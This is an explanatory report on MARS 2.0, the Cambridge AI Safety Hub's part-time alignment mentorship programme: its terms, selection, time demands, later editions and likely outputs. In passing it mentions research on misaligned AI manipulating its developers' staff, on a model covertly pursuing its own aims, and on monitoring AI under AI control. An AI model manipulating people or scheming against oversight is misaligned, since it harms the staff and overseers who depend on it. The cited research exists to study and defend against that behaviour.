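# MARS 2.0: the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's second research mentorship cohort (recruited in 2024, run in 2025)

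## What MARS 2.0 offered: the organisers' own description

MARS 2.0 was the second edition of Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS), a part-time programme for people who want to begin research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), a small organisation in Cambridge, UK, runs the programme. Mentors, who are experienced researchers, propose projects, choose teams from the applicants and guide the work for two or three months. CAISH recruited for the second edition in autumn 2024 and scheduled it for 13 January to 15 April 2025.

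AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub defines more broadly as the problem of ensuring that AI systems "don't cause catastrophic failures" as they become more powerful and complex. In its *Mission* statement, the Hub argues that a powerful misaligned system could be the greatest threat humanity has ever faced, and that few people work seriously on the problem. MARS is one of its attempts to get more people to do so.

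### CAISH and research mentorship

On its students' union page, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) lists MARS alongside introductory courses, paper discussions with guest researchers, and social events. MARS was for people who knew something about the field but had not yet done research in it. In early 2025, complete beginners could take a six-week course, advertised by CAISH in *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, which involved three to five hours of workshops and reading a week and required no background in AI. People who had already finished a programme such as MARS could apply for a week in Cambridge, organised by Meridian and CAISH from 6 to 12 April 2025, to turn research ideas into funding proposals.

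All three activities fell between January and April 2025, and CAISH had few people to run them. *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, a February advertisement for another organiser, listed two full-time-equivalent staff. They worked from the office of Meridian, a Cambridge research hub, and their formal employer was Meridian Impact CIC, according to *Apply / What I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, a post by CAISH co-director Harrison. Some of CAISH's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Cambridge AI Safety Hub operating costs* lists £164,884 for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats and salaries. The grant supported CAISH as a whole, so the figure doesn't show how much went to MARS 2.0.

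Employers want evidence that a candidate can do research, and newcomers can rarely produce it without a supervisor. Research mentorship programmes provide that supervision. When recruiting for spring 2025, the organisers of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, said that mentors get more research done and practise managing a team, while mentees build skills and find out whether the work suits them. They said both also come away with something concrete to show a future employer.

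The programmes differ mainly in how much time they require. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a paper inviting mathematicians into the field, recommends MATS and SPAR to newcomers looking for a mentor and a first project. MATS's *Summer 2026* fellowship is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, while SPAR is part-time and remote. The guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) lists MARS and SPAR among the part-time, unpaid fellowships, which participants can combine with a full-time job. It singles out MARS for opening with a full-time week in person, which the guide's author considers good for networking.

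### The announcement and its dates

Most of what follows comes from *MARS 2.0*, the web page on which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) advertised the programme. CAISH wrote it to attract applicants and mentors before any team existed, and warned that the dates might shift a little. The page is good evidence of what CAISH offered, but it can't show what happened next, such as whether teams met less often than CAISH intended or dropped a project halfway. CAISH updated the page at least once, to add that applications had closed. But the entry for the closing symposium still ends with "Precise details to come", so nobody seems to have updated the page afterwards to record how the programme went.

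Applications closed on 24 November. CAISH didn't give the year, but it must have been 2024 because the programme started in January 2025. The deadline for that winter's MATS programme was 6 October, and the deadline for SPAR's spring round was 8 January, so anyone who had missed the MATS deadline could still apply to MARS and have SPAR as a fallback.

### Selection

Applicants went through two stages. Everyone first completed the same general application, which could include a coding test or written assignment for selected candidates. Promising candidates then went forward for particular research teams, whose mentors could ask targeted questions, hold an interview or set a take-home task. CAISH could also run its own short interviews or work tests before passing candidates on to a mentor.

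So a strong general application did not guarantee a place, because a candidate also had to suit a project. The projects may not all have existed yet. CAISH reviewed applications from mentors and participants as they came in, and the same page has advice for prospective mentors but no list of projects. As far as the page shows, someone applying in November would have applied before finding out what the research was.

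CAISH offered a technical track and a governance track. It wanted technical applicants to have a strong foundation in programming and a background in machine learning, and governance applicants to have strong analytical and writing skills and an interest in AI policy. Individual projects could add other requirements. The fields CAISH named were computer science, mathematics, cybersecurity and hardware engineering, and, for the governance track, policy, philosophy and the social sciences.

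CAISH encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet all of these requirements, and wrote that it valued "potential and motivation over previous research experience". Undergraduates, recent graduates and professionals could all apply, despite the word "Students" in the programme's name. Mentors may have been less lenient, because they assessed candidates for a specific piece of work and had only a few months to complete it.

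Being a CAISH member may have helped applicants. In its *Membership Application*, CAISH promises members priority consideration for its research programmes, but it does not say how that priority works or whether it applied to this round.

CAISH designed MARS 2.0 mainly for people in the UK, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London. Applicants from abroad were welcome if they could attend the opening week, meet regularly in UK or European time zones and commit about eight hours a week. Mentors could take part remotely, though CAISH might prefer those able to come to Cambridge.

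### From the kick-off week to the final presentations

The programme was to open on Monday 13 January with an intensive week in Cambridge, where teams would start their projects and attend workshops and talks. CAISH gave the end date as Friday 17 January in its description of the format, but as Sunday 19 January in its conditions for international applicants. Perhaps the work was to finish on Friday and the accommodation on Sunday, but CAISH did not say. Either date would have suited Cambridge students, because the university's Lent term began on 21 January, according to *Call for applications Visiting Researchers 2025*, a notice from a research centre at the university.

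Some later evidence suggests that the week went ahead. When the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) recruited mentors for the third edition in spring 2025, it wrote that the in-person part had earned "broadly positive reviews" from mentors and participants in previous iterations, particularly for giving projects momentum. Only two editions had come before, so the plural should include MARS 2.0. The praise itself deserves less weight, because CAISH was advertising the programme and published no survey to support it.

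After the first week, the research would continue remotely. Each team would meet once a week on its own, at a time its members chose, and once a week with its mentor, who would decide the format. Teams would also meet weekly with a research manager, who would help with planning and progress separately from the mentor. CAISH planned optional in-person co-working sessions for teams in Cambridge, Oxford or London, and promised socials and guest speakers for everyone.

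CAISH described the mentor meetings inconsistently. It told participants that they would see their mentor every week, but told mentors to hold "weekly or biweekly check-ins". "Biweekly" presumably meant every second week, so a mentor could have kept to the terms and still given the team half the meetings it expected.

The programme was to end with each group presenting its research. The format section of the page puts the presentations in April, but further down CAISH describes a "MARS Research Symposium" at the start of the Easter break, which points to late March, since Lent term ended on 21 March. These could be separate events, but more likely CAISH assembled the page from texts written at different times. The April week for funding proposals is weak evidence for the earlier date. It was open to people who had completed MARS and began nine days before MARS 2.0 was due to finish, though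 the organisers may have had graduates of the first edition in mind.

### Terms and time

Participants worked as volunteers. CAISH covered their accommodation and meals during the kick-off week and contributed £100 towards travel, enough for a train from London or Oxford but not for most flights. Mentors received the same accommodation and meals, and up to £400 for travel. The page lists no fee for them. MATS, which ran from 6 January to 14 March that winter, paid its participants a stipend of $12,000. An unpaid programme suits people who are studying or have a salary, and they can only work on it in the hours their course or job leaves free.

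CAISH asked for approximately 8 hours a week in the page's format section and in its conditions for international applicants, but the section on time commitment lists "8-15+ hours/week", depending on the project. Fifteen hours is almost two working days, a serious demand on someone with a full-time job.

CAISH published no total for the hours involved, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. There were about 12 weeks between the end of the kick-off week and 15 April, so each participant would have worked about 96 hours at 8 hours a week, or 180 at 15. If the work instead ended with a symposium in late March, the period was about nine weeks and the range is 72 to 135 hours. The kick-off week might add another 40 hours if participants treated it as a normal working week.

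A participant on the longer schedule had the equivalent of two and a half to four and a half weeks of full-time work. That is three to six times as long as the 30-hour project sprint that BlueDot, a provider of AI safety courses, offers beginners, and between a quarter and a half of the time a MATS participant could work in ten 40-hour weeks. Some of the time would go on learning tools and reading earlier papers, because CAISH did not require research experience.

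That amount of time suits a project with one narrow question and materials that already exist. A technical team could run a known test on several available models, or repeat a published experiment with one condition changed. A governance team could write a paper on a single policy proposal. Collecting a large new dataset, or training a model from scratch before the real experiment can start, would use up most of the time. CAISH similarly told mentors that the ideal project should let mentees reach "meaningful milestones in 2-3 months of part-time work".

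Working in teams eases this limit somewhat. CAISH did not state the size of the teams, but four people on the same schedule would have 384 to 720 hours in total, about as many as one MATS participant has in ten weeks, or more. They would lose some of that time to coordination, since each would work only one or two days a week, and not necessarily the same days. Still, CAISH told applicants that earlier participants had published at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, and on the preprint server arXiv. It did not say how much of that work they did after the programme had ended.

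CAISH expected much less time from mentors, about 10 hours each in the kick-off week and regular check-ins afterwards. If each check-in lasted an hour, the weekly minimum at MATS, a mentor would have spent 22 hours in total with twelve weekly meetings, or 16 with six fortnightly ones. A team would then have received between 45 and 63 per cent of its mentor's time in the first week, leaving few supervised hours to correct a project that had started in the wrong direction. This helps to explain why CAISH cared so much about getting people to Cambridge.

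### Applicants, participants and projects

CAISH gave no numbers for MARS 2.0 in its announcement, and no count of applicants, participants, mentors or projects has been found elsewhere. Among comparable programmes, SPAR advertised 46 projects for spring 2025, and MATS's Summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. CAISH promised more than 20 projects for the 2026 edition of MARS in an invitation to mathematics students at Oxford, but a programme can grow a lot in a year and a half. SPAR had grown to more than 130 projects by spring 2026.

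The acceptance rate is just as uncertain. The *Roadmap* guide puts the chance of getting into SPAR in autumn 2025 at about 20 per cent for someone who applied to three to five projects, and describes MARS as more selective. If both were also true a year earlier, fewer than one applicant in five got into MARS 2.0. But the guide gives no figure for MARS, and it was written in 2026, after CAISH had run further editions.

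## How MARS 2.0 compares with the editions before and after it

The MARS 2.0 web page describes outside mentors, time together in Cambridge and remote projects. No similar page for the first edition has turned up, but acknowledgements to MARS in two research papers from 2024 show that at least some of these features predate MARS 2.0.

### The first edition

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) thanks MARS for "setting up the collaboration between a subset of authors" and for funding computing and in-person research sprints. The paper came out in June 2024, seven months before MARS 2.0 began, so in-person work must go back to the first edition. The paper doesn't give the location of the sprints, though Cambridge is the obvious guess.

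The second paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip et al., 2024), came out in December 2024, also too early for MARS 2.0. It thanked MARS in almost the same words, this time for bringing together all four authors, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Jason Gross. All four had also worked on the June paper, so they were presumably part of the "subset".

The first edition probably involved remote work too. A team that shares an office doesn't need a grant to meet in person, and some of the June paper's authors spent time at Constellation and FAR Labs, two research offices in Berkeley, California.

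It is harder to establish whether the first edition had mentors from outside Cambridge. The June paper gives an MIT email address for Gross but doesn't list affiliations, and neither paper names a MARS mentor. Gross led the project and managed the team, which sounds like a mentor's job. If Gross was the mentor, the first edition probably had one from outside Cambridge, although a university email address is weak evidence of where someone works. CAISH had arranged supervision even earlier. According to ERA's *2023 Mentors*, a list from another research fellowship, Herbie Bradley supervised several AI safety projects through CAISH, but the list does not mention MARS. Bradley was both a Cambridge PhD student and a researcher at EleutherAI, an AI research group.

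MARS was also only one of several supporters of the June paper by Gross and colleagues. The Alignment Research Center funded the project, and its founder, Paul Christiano, gave the initial support. MATS's page for the paper lists one co-author, Thomas Kwa, as a MATS fellow. MARS may well have added people to an existing project.

### Proving that a small network works

The project belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a neural network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Researchers usually test such explanations with experiments. Gross and colleagues instead used an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

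They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to find the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiments K was 4, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them and counting the correct answers gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64.

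Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the full check takes about a minute for four numbers, and he compared the computation needed for twenty to training GPT-4. With 64 possible values per number, this comparison greatly understates the computation, because sixteen extra numbers multiply the possible inputs by 64¹⁶. On the same hardware, the check would take about 10²³ years.

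A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. These networks have a single attention step, in which they give each number in the sequence a weight and then mostly copy the numbers with the most weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This let Gross and colleagues check far fewer sequences. They showed that they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the last position, and one other. If the network finds the maximum when each smaller number appears as the only distraction, it will also find the maximum when several appear together. The work then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of K. Lengthening the sequence from four numbers to twenty makes this proof roughly 25 times as long, while the full check becomes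 almost 10²⁹ times as long.

The shorter proof gives a weaker result. On average across 151 trained networks, the full check gave an accuracy of 99.92 per cent and took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The shorter proof guaranteed 95.31 per cent and took about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer. An even shorter proof, which treats all numbers well below the maximum as a single case, needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. Without a particular trick for adding up worst cases, that figure fell to 34.9 per cent, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing.

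Gross and coauthors compared 102 proof strategies in this way. Shorter proofs tended to need a more detailed explanation of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, because a bad explanation produces a long proof or a poor guarantee. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way to measure understanding, because proofs about large models are so hard to obtain.

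One reason for this difficulty is noise. Every network has small components that nobody can explain. In practice their effects mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, and over several steps this can make the guarantee worthless. The networks were also tiny, and Gross and colleagues conceded that their proofs had not led to qualitatively new insights. Still, the paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

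Gross ran the four-number experiments, devised the proof strategies and wrote up the formal proofs. Yip, who seems the most likely of the four to have joined MARS as a participant, worked with two others on case studies unrelated to the largest-number task. The December paper, with Yip as first author, may have developed from one of these case studies.

That paper studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of this computation but treated one part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. They used this to set an upper limit on the layer's error without running every input. In their main network the guaranteed limit was between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency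 of the curve, while the real error was only 3 to 5 per cent. The guarantee is loose, but it extended the method to a kind of layer the first paper left out. All their experiments took less than 1,000 hours on a graphics card, which is realistic for a part-time team.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross used similar proofs in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) to check an explanation of networks trained on problems from group theory. They obtained guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. The explanation was wrong for many of the networks where the proof failed.

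A person still had to write a proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), with Gross as one of its two corresponding authors, describes a possible way around this. A crosscoder breaks down a network's activity across many layers into a common set of features, and in principle a program could turn those features into a proof. The method gives meaningful limits for single MLP layers, but for a whole model the errors are still too large to guarantee anything useful. Two years after the first paper, these proofs remain a research tool and can't certify a large language model.

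### Terms from 2025 to 2026

CAISH's own announcements make the later editions easier to compare. The table gives what CAISH planned.

| Edition | Dates | In-person part | Pay for mentors | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before June 2024 | Research sprints, place unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| MARS 2.0 | 13 January to 15 April 2025 | Opening week in Cambridge | None mentioned | Unknown |
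| Third | 7 July to mid or late September 2025 | Opening week in Cambridge | $30 an hour | Unknown |
| Fourth | 1 December 2025 to February 2026 | Week in Cambridge | None mentioned | Unknown |
| Fifth | July to September or October 2026 | Sprint week in Oxford, or possibly Cambridge | None mentioned | More than 20 |

In its recruitment notice for the third edition, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) offered mentors $30 an hour. CAISH again asked mentors for about 10 hours in the opening week. *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application* lists ten remote weeks, so with an hour for each weekly check-in, a mentor would have earned about $600 for 20 hours of work.

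It is unclear whether MARS 2.0 paid its mentors. Its web page lists no fee for them, but a form or an email to mentors could have mentioned one. The page describes the programme as voluntary, but this refers to the participants, and CAISH also called the third edition "volunteer-based" in the same notice that offered mentors money. CAISH may therefore have started paying mentors in summer 2025, or may only have started advertising the payment then. The opening page of CAISH's *MARS 4.0 Mentor Application* also lists no fee, but this does not show that CAISH had stopped paying mentors by the fourth edition.

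A feature's absence from the page for one edition is weak evidence that the edition lacked it. The first edition provided money for computing, as both papers from 2024 confirm, but the MARS 2.0 page does not mention any. The fifth edition offered more than $2,000 per team, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), an events listing that CAISH does not run. Perhaps CAISH cut the funding for a year or two, but it could just as easily have left it out of the advertisement. The governance track, the research managers and the two-stage application first appear on the MARS 2.0 page, but they might also be older.

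Even the opening week may not have been new. The acknowledgements mention "sprints", and CAISH was still calling the opening week a "sprint week" in 2026, so the word may have meant the same thing in the first edition. But the plural could also mean that first-edition teams met several times and that CAISH later replaced these meetings with one week at the start.

MARS 2.0 offered a flat £100 for travel. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Participant Application* offered up to $100 within Europe and up to about $500 for long flights. A year later the programme, once aimed mainly at people in the UK, invited computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana to apply and promised to cover airfare, lodging, meals and visa costs for the sprint week (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026). Participants still received no pay.

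The fourth and fifth editions also gave applicants more time to prepare for the trip, which was useful for anyone who needed a visa. The gap between the application deadline and the first day in Cambridge was 50 days for both MARS 2.0 and the third edition, 61 days for the fourth, and at least 71 for the fifth.

Selection changed less, and the third and fourth editions kept the two stages of MARS 2.0. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) warned in its *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* that the second stage could take up to two hours per mentor, so applying to four mentors might take a full working day. CAISH expected mostly students to apply for the third edition, but students or early- or mid-career professionals for the fourth. In 2026 it replaced "Alignment Research Students" in the programme's name with "Alignment Researchers" to match.

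By then MARS clearly had outside mentors. In its invitation to mathematics students at Oxford, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) named mentors from the University of Cagliari, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the interpretability company Goodfire, among others. It also announced that the sprint week would move to Oxford "despite 'Cambridge' in our name". The notice to Purdue students, last updated six days after the Oxford invitation appeared, still placed the week in Cambridge. Oxford seems more likely, because CAISH took care to explain the change in its invitation, whereas the Purdue notice mentions Cambridge only in passing. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker lists two possible weeks in July and a sixth edition in December 2026, but it also gives Cambridge as the location.

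In spring 2025, shortly after MARS 2.0, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) told prospective mentors that MARS was closest to SPAR in its format and applicants. Projects at SPAR also last three months. CAISH wrote that the main difference was MARS's in-person component. MARS already had this component by June 2024, before CAISH opened applications for the second edition.

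## Mentors, projects and publications that can be traced

A conference talk from March 2025 and a paper on safety cases from July 2025 very probably came out of MARS 2.0. Together they give the names of five likely participants and two likely mentors.

### Telling the editions apart

The best evidence that a project came from MARS 2.0 would be a paper or post whose author names the edition. Participants sometimes do this, as when one called "Goal Crystallisation" a "MARS 4.0 project", but no equally clear statement about MARS 2.0 has turned up. Every attribution to this cohort is therefore an inference, and a sound one needs both a mention of MARS and a date that fits.

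A mention of MARS does not by itself show that a paper came from the second cohort, because first-edition teams, including Gross and colleagues, also thanked MARS. A date without a mention of MARS is even weaker evidence. MATS and SPAR were also running in early 2025, so an AI safety paper from those months could have come from either of them or from no programme at all.

Publication dates also help identify the cohort only for early papers. A paper from spring 2025 that acknowledges MARS probably came from MARS 2.0, unless a first-edition team took about a year to publish. The third edition ran from July to September 2025, so by that autumn the same acknowledgement could refer to either the second or the third cohort. Quick projects are therefore easier to trace. A MARS 2.0 team that spent another six months on its experiments could have published an excellent paper that nobody can now assign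 to an edition.

### A paper on safety cases

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes a framework for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) that cover the risk of an AI system manipulating the staff of the company that built it. Rishane Dassanayake, Mario Demetroudi, James Walpole and Lindley Lentati wrote the paper. Edward James Young and Jason R. Brown conceived the project, then guided the team and edited its drafts.

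This is almost exactly how CAISH divided the work between participants and mentors. The paper never calls Young and Brown mentors, so their role is also an inference, but Jason Brown was one of the two mentors for "Goal Crystallisation" a year later.

The four writers share first authorship and listed their names in random order, so the paper is cited under Dassanayake's name only by chance. The arrangement was sensible because each of them can show employers a first-author paper.

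All six authors list Meridian Impact, CAISH's parent organisation, as an affiliation. Lentati also lists Cambridge Inference, Brown lists the university's Computer Laboratory, and Young lists the university's engineering department. The other three list no other affiliation, so it is unclear whether they were students or had jobs.

Dassanayake and colleagues thank MARS for supporting the research, and Meridian Impact for "facilitating in-person collaboration", which would fit the kick-off week or the later co-working sessions. They don't name the edition, but the paper's date strongly suggests MARS 2.0. Third-edition teams started work on 7 July 2025 and would have had less than four weeks to produce a paper of more than 20 pages. A first-edition team is harder to rule out completely, but part of the framework follows a safety case sketch that Tomek Korbak and colleagues published in January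 2025, the month MARS 2.0 began.

The team kept working after the programme's scheduled end on 15 April. The paper discusses a model that Anthropic described in a May report, and it cites research from June. If all four writers continued at eight hours a week until the end of June, they added about 350 hours to the 384 they would have worked by mid-April at that rate. But they may have finished most of the paper in April and only updated it afterwards.

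The project suited people with little time, because the team ran no experiments and could adapt a general safety case framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues had published in 2024. Since the team only described tests that an AI company could carry out, the paper contains no evidence that the framework would work in practice.

Another part-time project on safety cases gives an idea of how much a team can do in this time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days in total. Four people on MARS 2.0's hours would have put in between 48 and 90 days by 15 April.

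The reviewers found serious gaps in DeepMind's argument. For example, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and had assumed that only a system as stealthy as the most skilled humans could cause it. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. So a few months of part-time work can produce useful research on safety cases, at least when the team starts from an existing argument or framework.

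### The two likely mentors

CAISH promised applicants experienced researchers as mentors. Young had research experience, but apparently not much in AI safety. *Edward Young*, an undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes him as a PhD student with a background in mathematics and statistics who was building computational models of brain function and "currently transitioning" into AI safety.

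Young did have a lot of teaching experience. According to CSaP, Young had taught Cambridge undergraduates and helped design the curriculum for ML4Good, which runs ten-day introductions to AI safety. Young had also given a lecture series on large language models in partnership with CAISH, so the organisers may have known Young before MARS 2.0. Teaching experience is valuable in a programme for people who have never done research in the field, though a mentor newer to AI safety may find it harder to tell which questions are worth three months of a team's work.

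Young and Brown are also the last two of seven authors on *AgentMisalignment*, a June 2025 paper on measuring how readily AI agents misbehave. No link between that paper and MARS has been confirmed. The date would fit a second MARS 2.0 team with the same mentors, but researchers can also supervise people through other programmes or outside any programme.

### Tim Hua's talk in London

On 27 March 2025, Tim Hua gave a short talk about monitoring AI systems more effectively on a fixed budget at ControlConf, a two-day conference in London on AI control. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the three hosts, gives Hua's affiliation as MARS.

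The attribution to MARS 2.0 is an inference, but a safe one, because the programme was then in its eleventh week and no other edition was running. Two other speakers gave their affiliation as Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship, so speakers at this event seem to have normally listed their current programme. Hua could in theory have been a graduate of the first edition, but would then have been using its name at least nine months after the work that Gross and colleagues published.

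Hua's talk is also the best evidence that a MARS 2.0 team had results before the programme ended. It was one of eleven lightning talks over the two days, and early findings can be enough for a few minutes, but Hua had something to present to specialists after about ten weeks.

The summary doesn't name Hua's teammates or mentor. Redwood Research was another of the hosts, and CAISH has listed it among its mentors' organisations. That makes a Redwood mentor an obvious guess, but no other evidence supports it.

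Both projects linked to MARS 2.0 deal at least partly with AI control, while the two known papers from the first edition were about interpretability. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's interests may have shifted in the same direction. When it recruited mentors for the third edition, it listed AI control among the areas it was "especially excited about" and did not mention interpretability. But two projects per edition are too few to show a trend, and the subjects also depended on which mentors applied.

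### Projects that left no trace

No other MARS 2.0 project has been confirmed in any area, including interpretability, evaluations of AI models and AI policy, even though CAISH had set up a track for governance. The safety case paper may have come from that track, since its authors describe it as a contribution to AI safety governance, but they don't say whether it did. No write-up on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, websites where researchers in the field often post their results, has been confirmed as MARS 2.0 work either.

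There were almost certainly more than two teams, since CAISH would be unlikely to organise two tracks, dedicated research managers and a final symposium for only two projects. Some teams may have published without mentioning MARS. Others may have written a private memo for a policy organisation, or stopped because their idea didn't work. CAISH could answer most of these questions from its own records, and a list of projects on its website would be enough to identify the teams.

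AI Safety Camp, another programme for people entering the field, did publish such a list. Its tenth edition ran in the same months, from January to April 2025, and afterwards it put out a page of project outputs that names each team's members, usually with the project lead first. Readers can therefore look up who worked on what without comparing dates and acknowledgements. MATS at least reported that its winter 2025 cohort had about 80 scholars and 40 mentors.

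CAISH later became more open about its projects. Its 2026 invitation to Oxford mathematicians described several in advance, including one with Pablo Villalobos that used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. An outsider who later found a paper on that subject by Villalobos and a few students could reasonably guess that it came from this project.

### CAISH's claims of success

While recruiting for the third edition in spring 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub wrote that previous participants had published at NeurIPS, ICML, EMNLP and ControlConf. It didn't break the list down by edition, but one can work out most of the breakdown from the dates.

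The mention of EMNLP can't refer to MARS 2.0, because CAISH was already advertising a publication there before the cohort started. The NeurIPS claim must concern 2024 or earlier, because the conference had not yet chosen its 2025 papers that spring. The paper by Gross and colleagues is the obvious match. ICML is a little less certain. Its main 2025 deadline fell at the end of January, so a MARS 2.0 team would have had to finish a paper less than three weeks after first meeting. A shorter paper for an ICML workshop is possible, but an earlier participant is much more likely.

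That leaves ControlConf, where Hua had given a lightning talk a few weeks before. A lightning talk wouldn't usually count as "published". FAR.AI put recordings of the conference online, but its summary doesn't mention any published papers.

So MARS 2.0 probably contributed one item to the list, a talk. The cohort had only just finished when CAISH wrote the notice, and conferences take months to review a paper, so having one item doesn't mean that the cohort did badly. The safety case paper, for example, came out too late to be included.

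CAISH also wrote that participants had received mentorship from researchers at Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, the University of Cambridge and other organisations. The mentors from outside Cambridge could have taken part in either edition, and the statement would be true even if each organisation had supplied only one. An applicant who read it might have expected a mentor from a well-known AI company, but the only two likely MARS 2.0 mentors who can be named, Young and Brown, worked at the University of Cambridge.

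Projects seem to have varied in quality. In the notice, CAISH told prospective mentors that, in its experience, their dedication and "a clear vision for the project" were a key factor in whether projects succeeded. It presumably learned this from some that had gone less well. It also encouraged mentors to withdraw if they didn't find suitable collaborators. If it gave MARS 2.0 mentors the same advice, some projects may never have started.

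### What a survey would add

CAISH's only public evidence of how participants felt is its remark that the in-person part got good reviews. MATS has published far more about its own programme. It surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and reported that scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and their mentorship at 8.1. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2.

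In the MATS survey, 38 per cent of scholars said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme. The median scholar also thought that research management had helped them get 10 per cent more done. MARS 2.0 had research managers too, but the 10 per cent figure doesn't carry over, because MATS scholars worked full-time and a weekly meeting takes up a much bigger share of MARS's eight-hour week.

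Ratings are a poor guide to the research itself, because people who have spent months with a helpful mentor and made new friends may recommend a programme warmly even if their project failed. MATS found something like this when it surveyed scholars who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Equal shares reported output that fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

Mentors' predictions have a similar weakness. MATS asked its winter mentors about 56 scholars, and they thought 77 per cent could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. The mentors had chosen most of these scholars themselves, and the figure doesn't measure how many papers the scholars went on to produce.

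Counting publications some time later gives firmer evidence. About five months after the extension, MATS found that 75 per cent of the scholars had published results in some form, and that conferences had accepted the work of 57 per cent of those. MATS had chosen this group from among its own scholars, so the figures can't confirm the mentors' predictions for the whole cohort. CAISH could have made the same count for MARS 2.0 in autumn 2025 with one email to each participant.

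Even a full count of projects and publications couldn't show what difference MARS made. MATS accepted only 15 per cent of its 429 applicants that winter, and people selected that strictly would often do well anyway. When MATS asked scholars what they would otherwise have done, 24 per cent said they would have done alignment research on their own and 13 per cent said they would have done it with another mentor.

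A fairer test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. CAISH selected participants in two stages, so the people who passed the general application but were not chosen by a mentor may form such a group. The comparison would still favour MARS somewhat, because mentors presumably picked the stronger candidates.

### Later careers

Some of the same names appear in later work on AI safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists a James Walpole as an author. The shared subject suggests this is the same person, but the review doesn't mention MARS. Its authors worked through a different part-time programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce.

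There is also a Tim Hua at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the METR staff profile *Tim Hua*, this person assesses the alignment of AI systems and previously worked on evaluations at Transluce, a research organisation. The name and field match those of the speaker in London, but the profile doesn't mention MARS. It lists two other fellowships, Astra and MATS, and an earlier job as an economist at Walmart. If this is the same person, any credit would be split between MARS and at least two other programmes.
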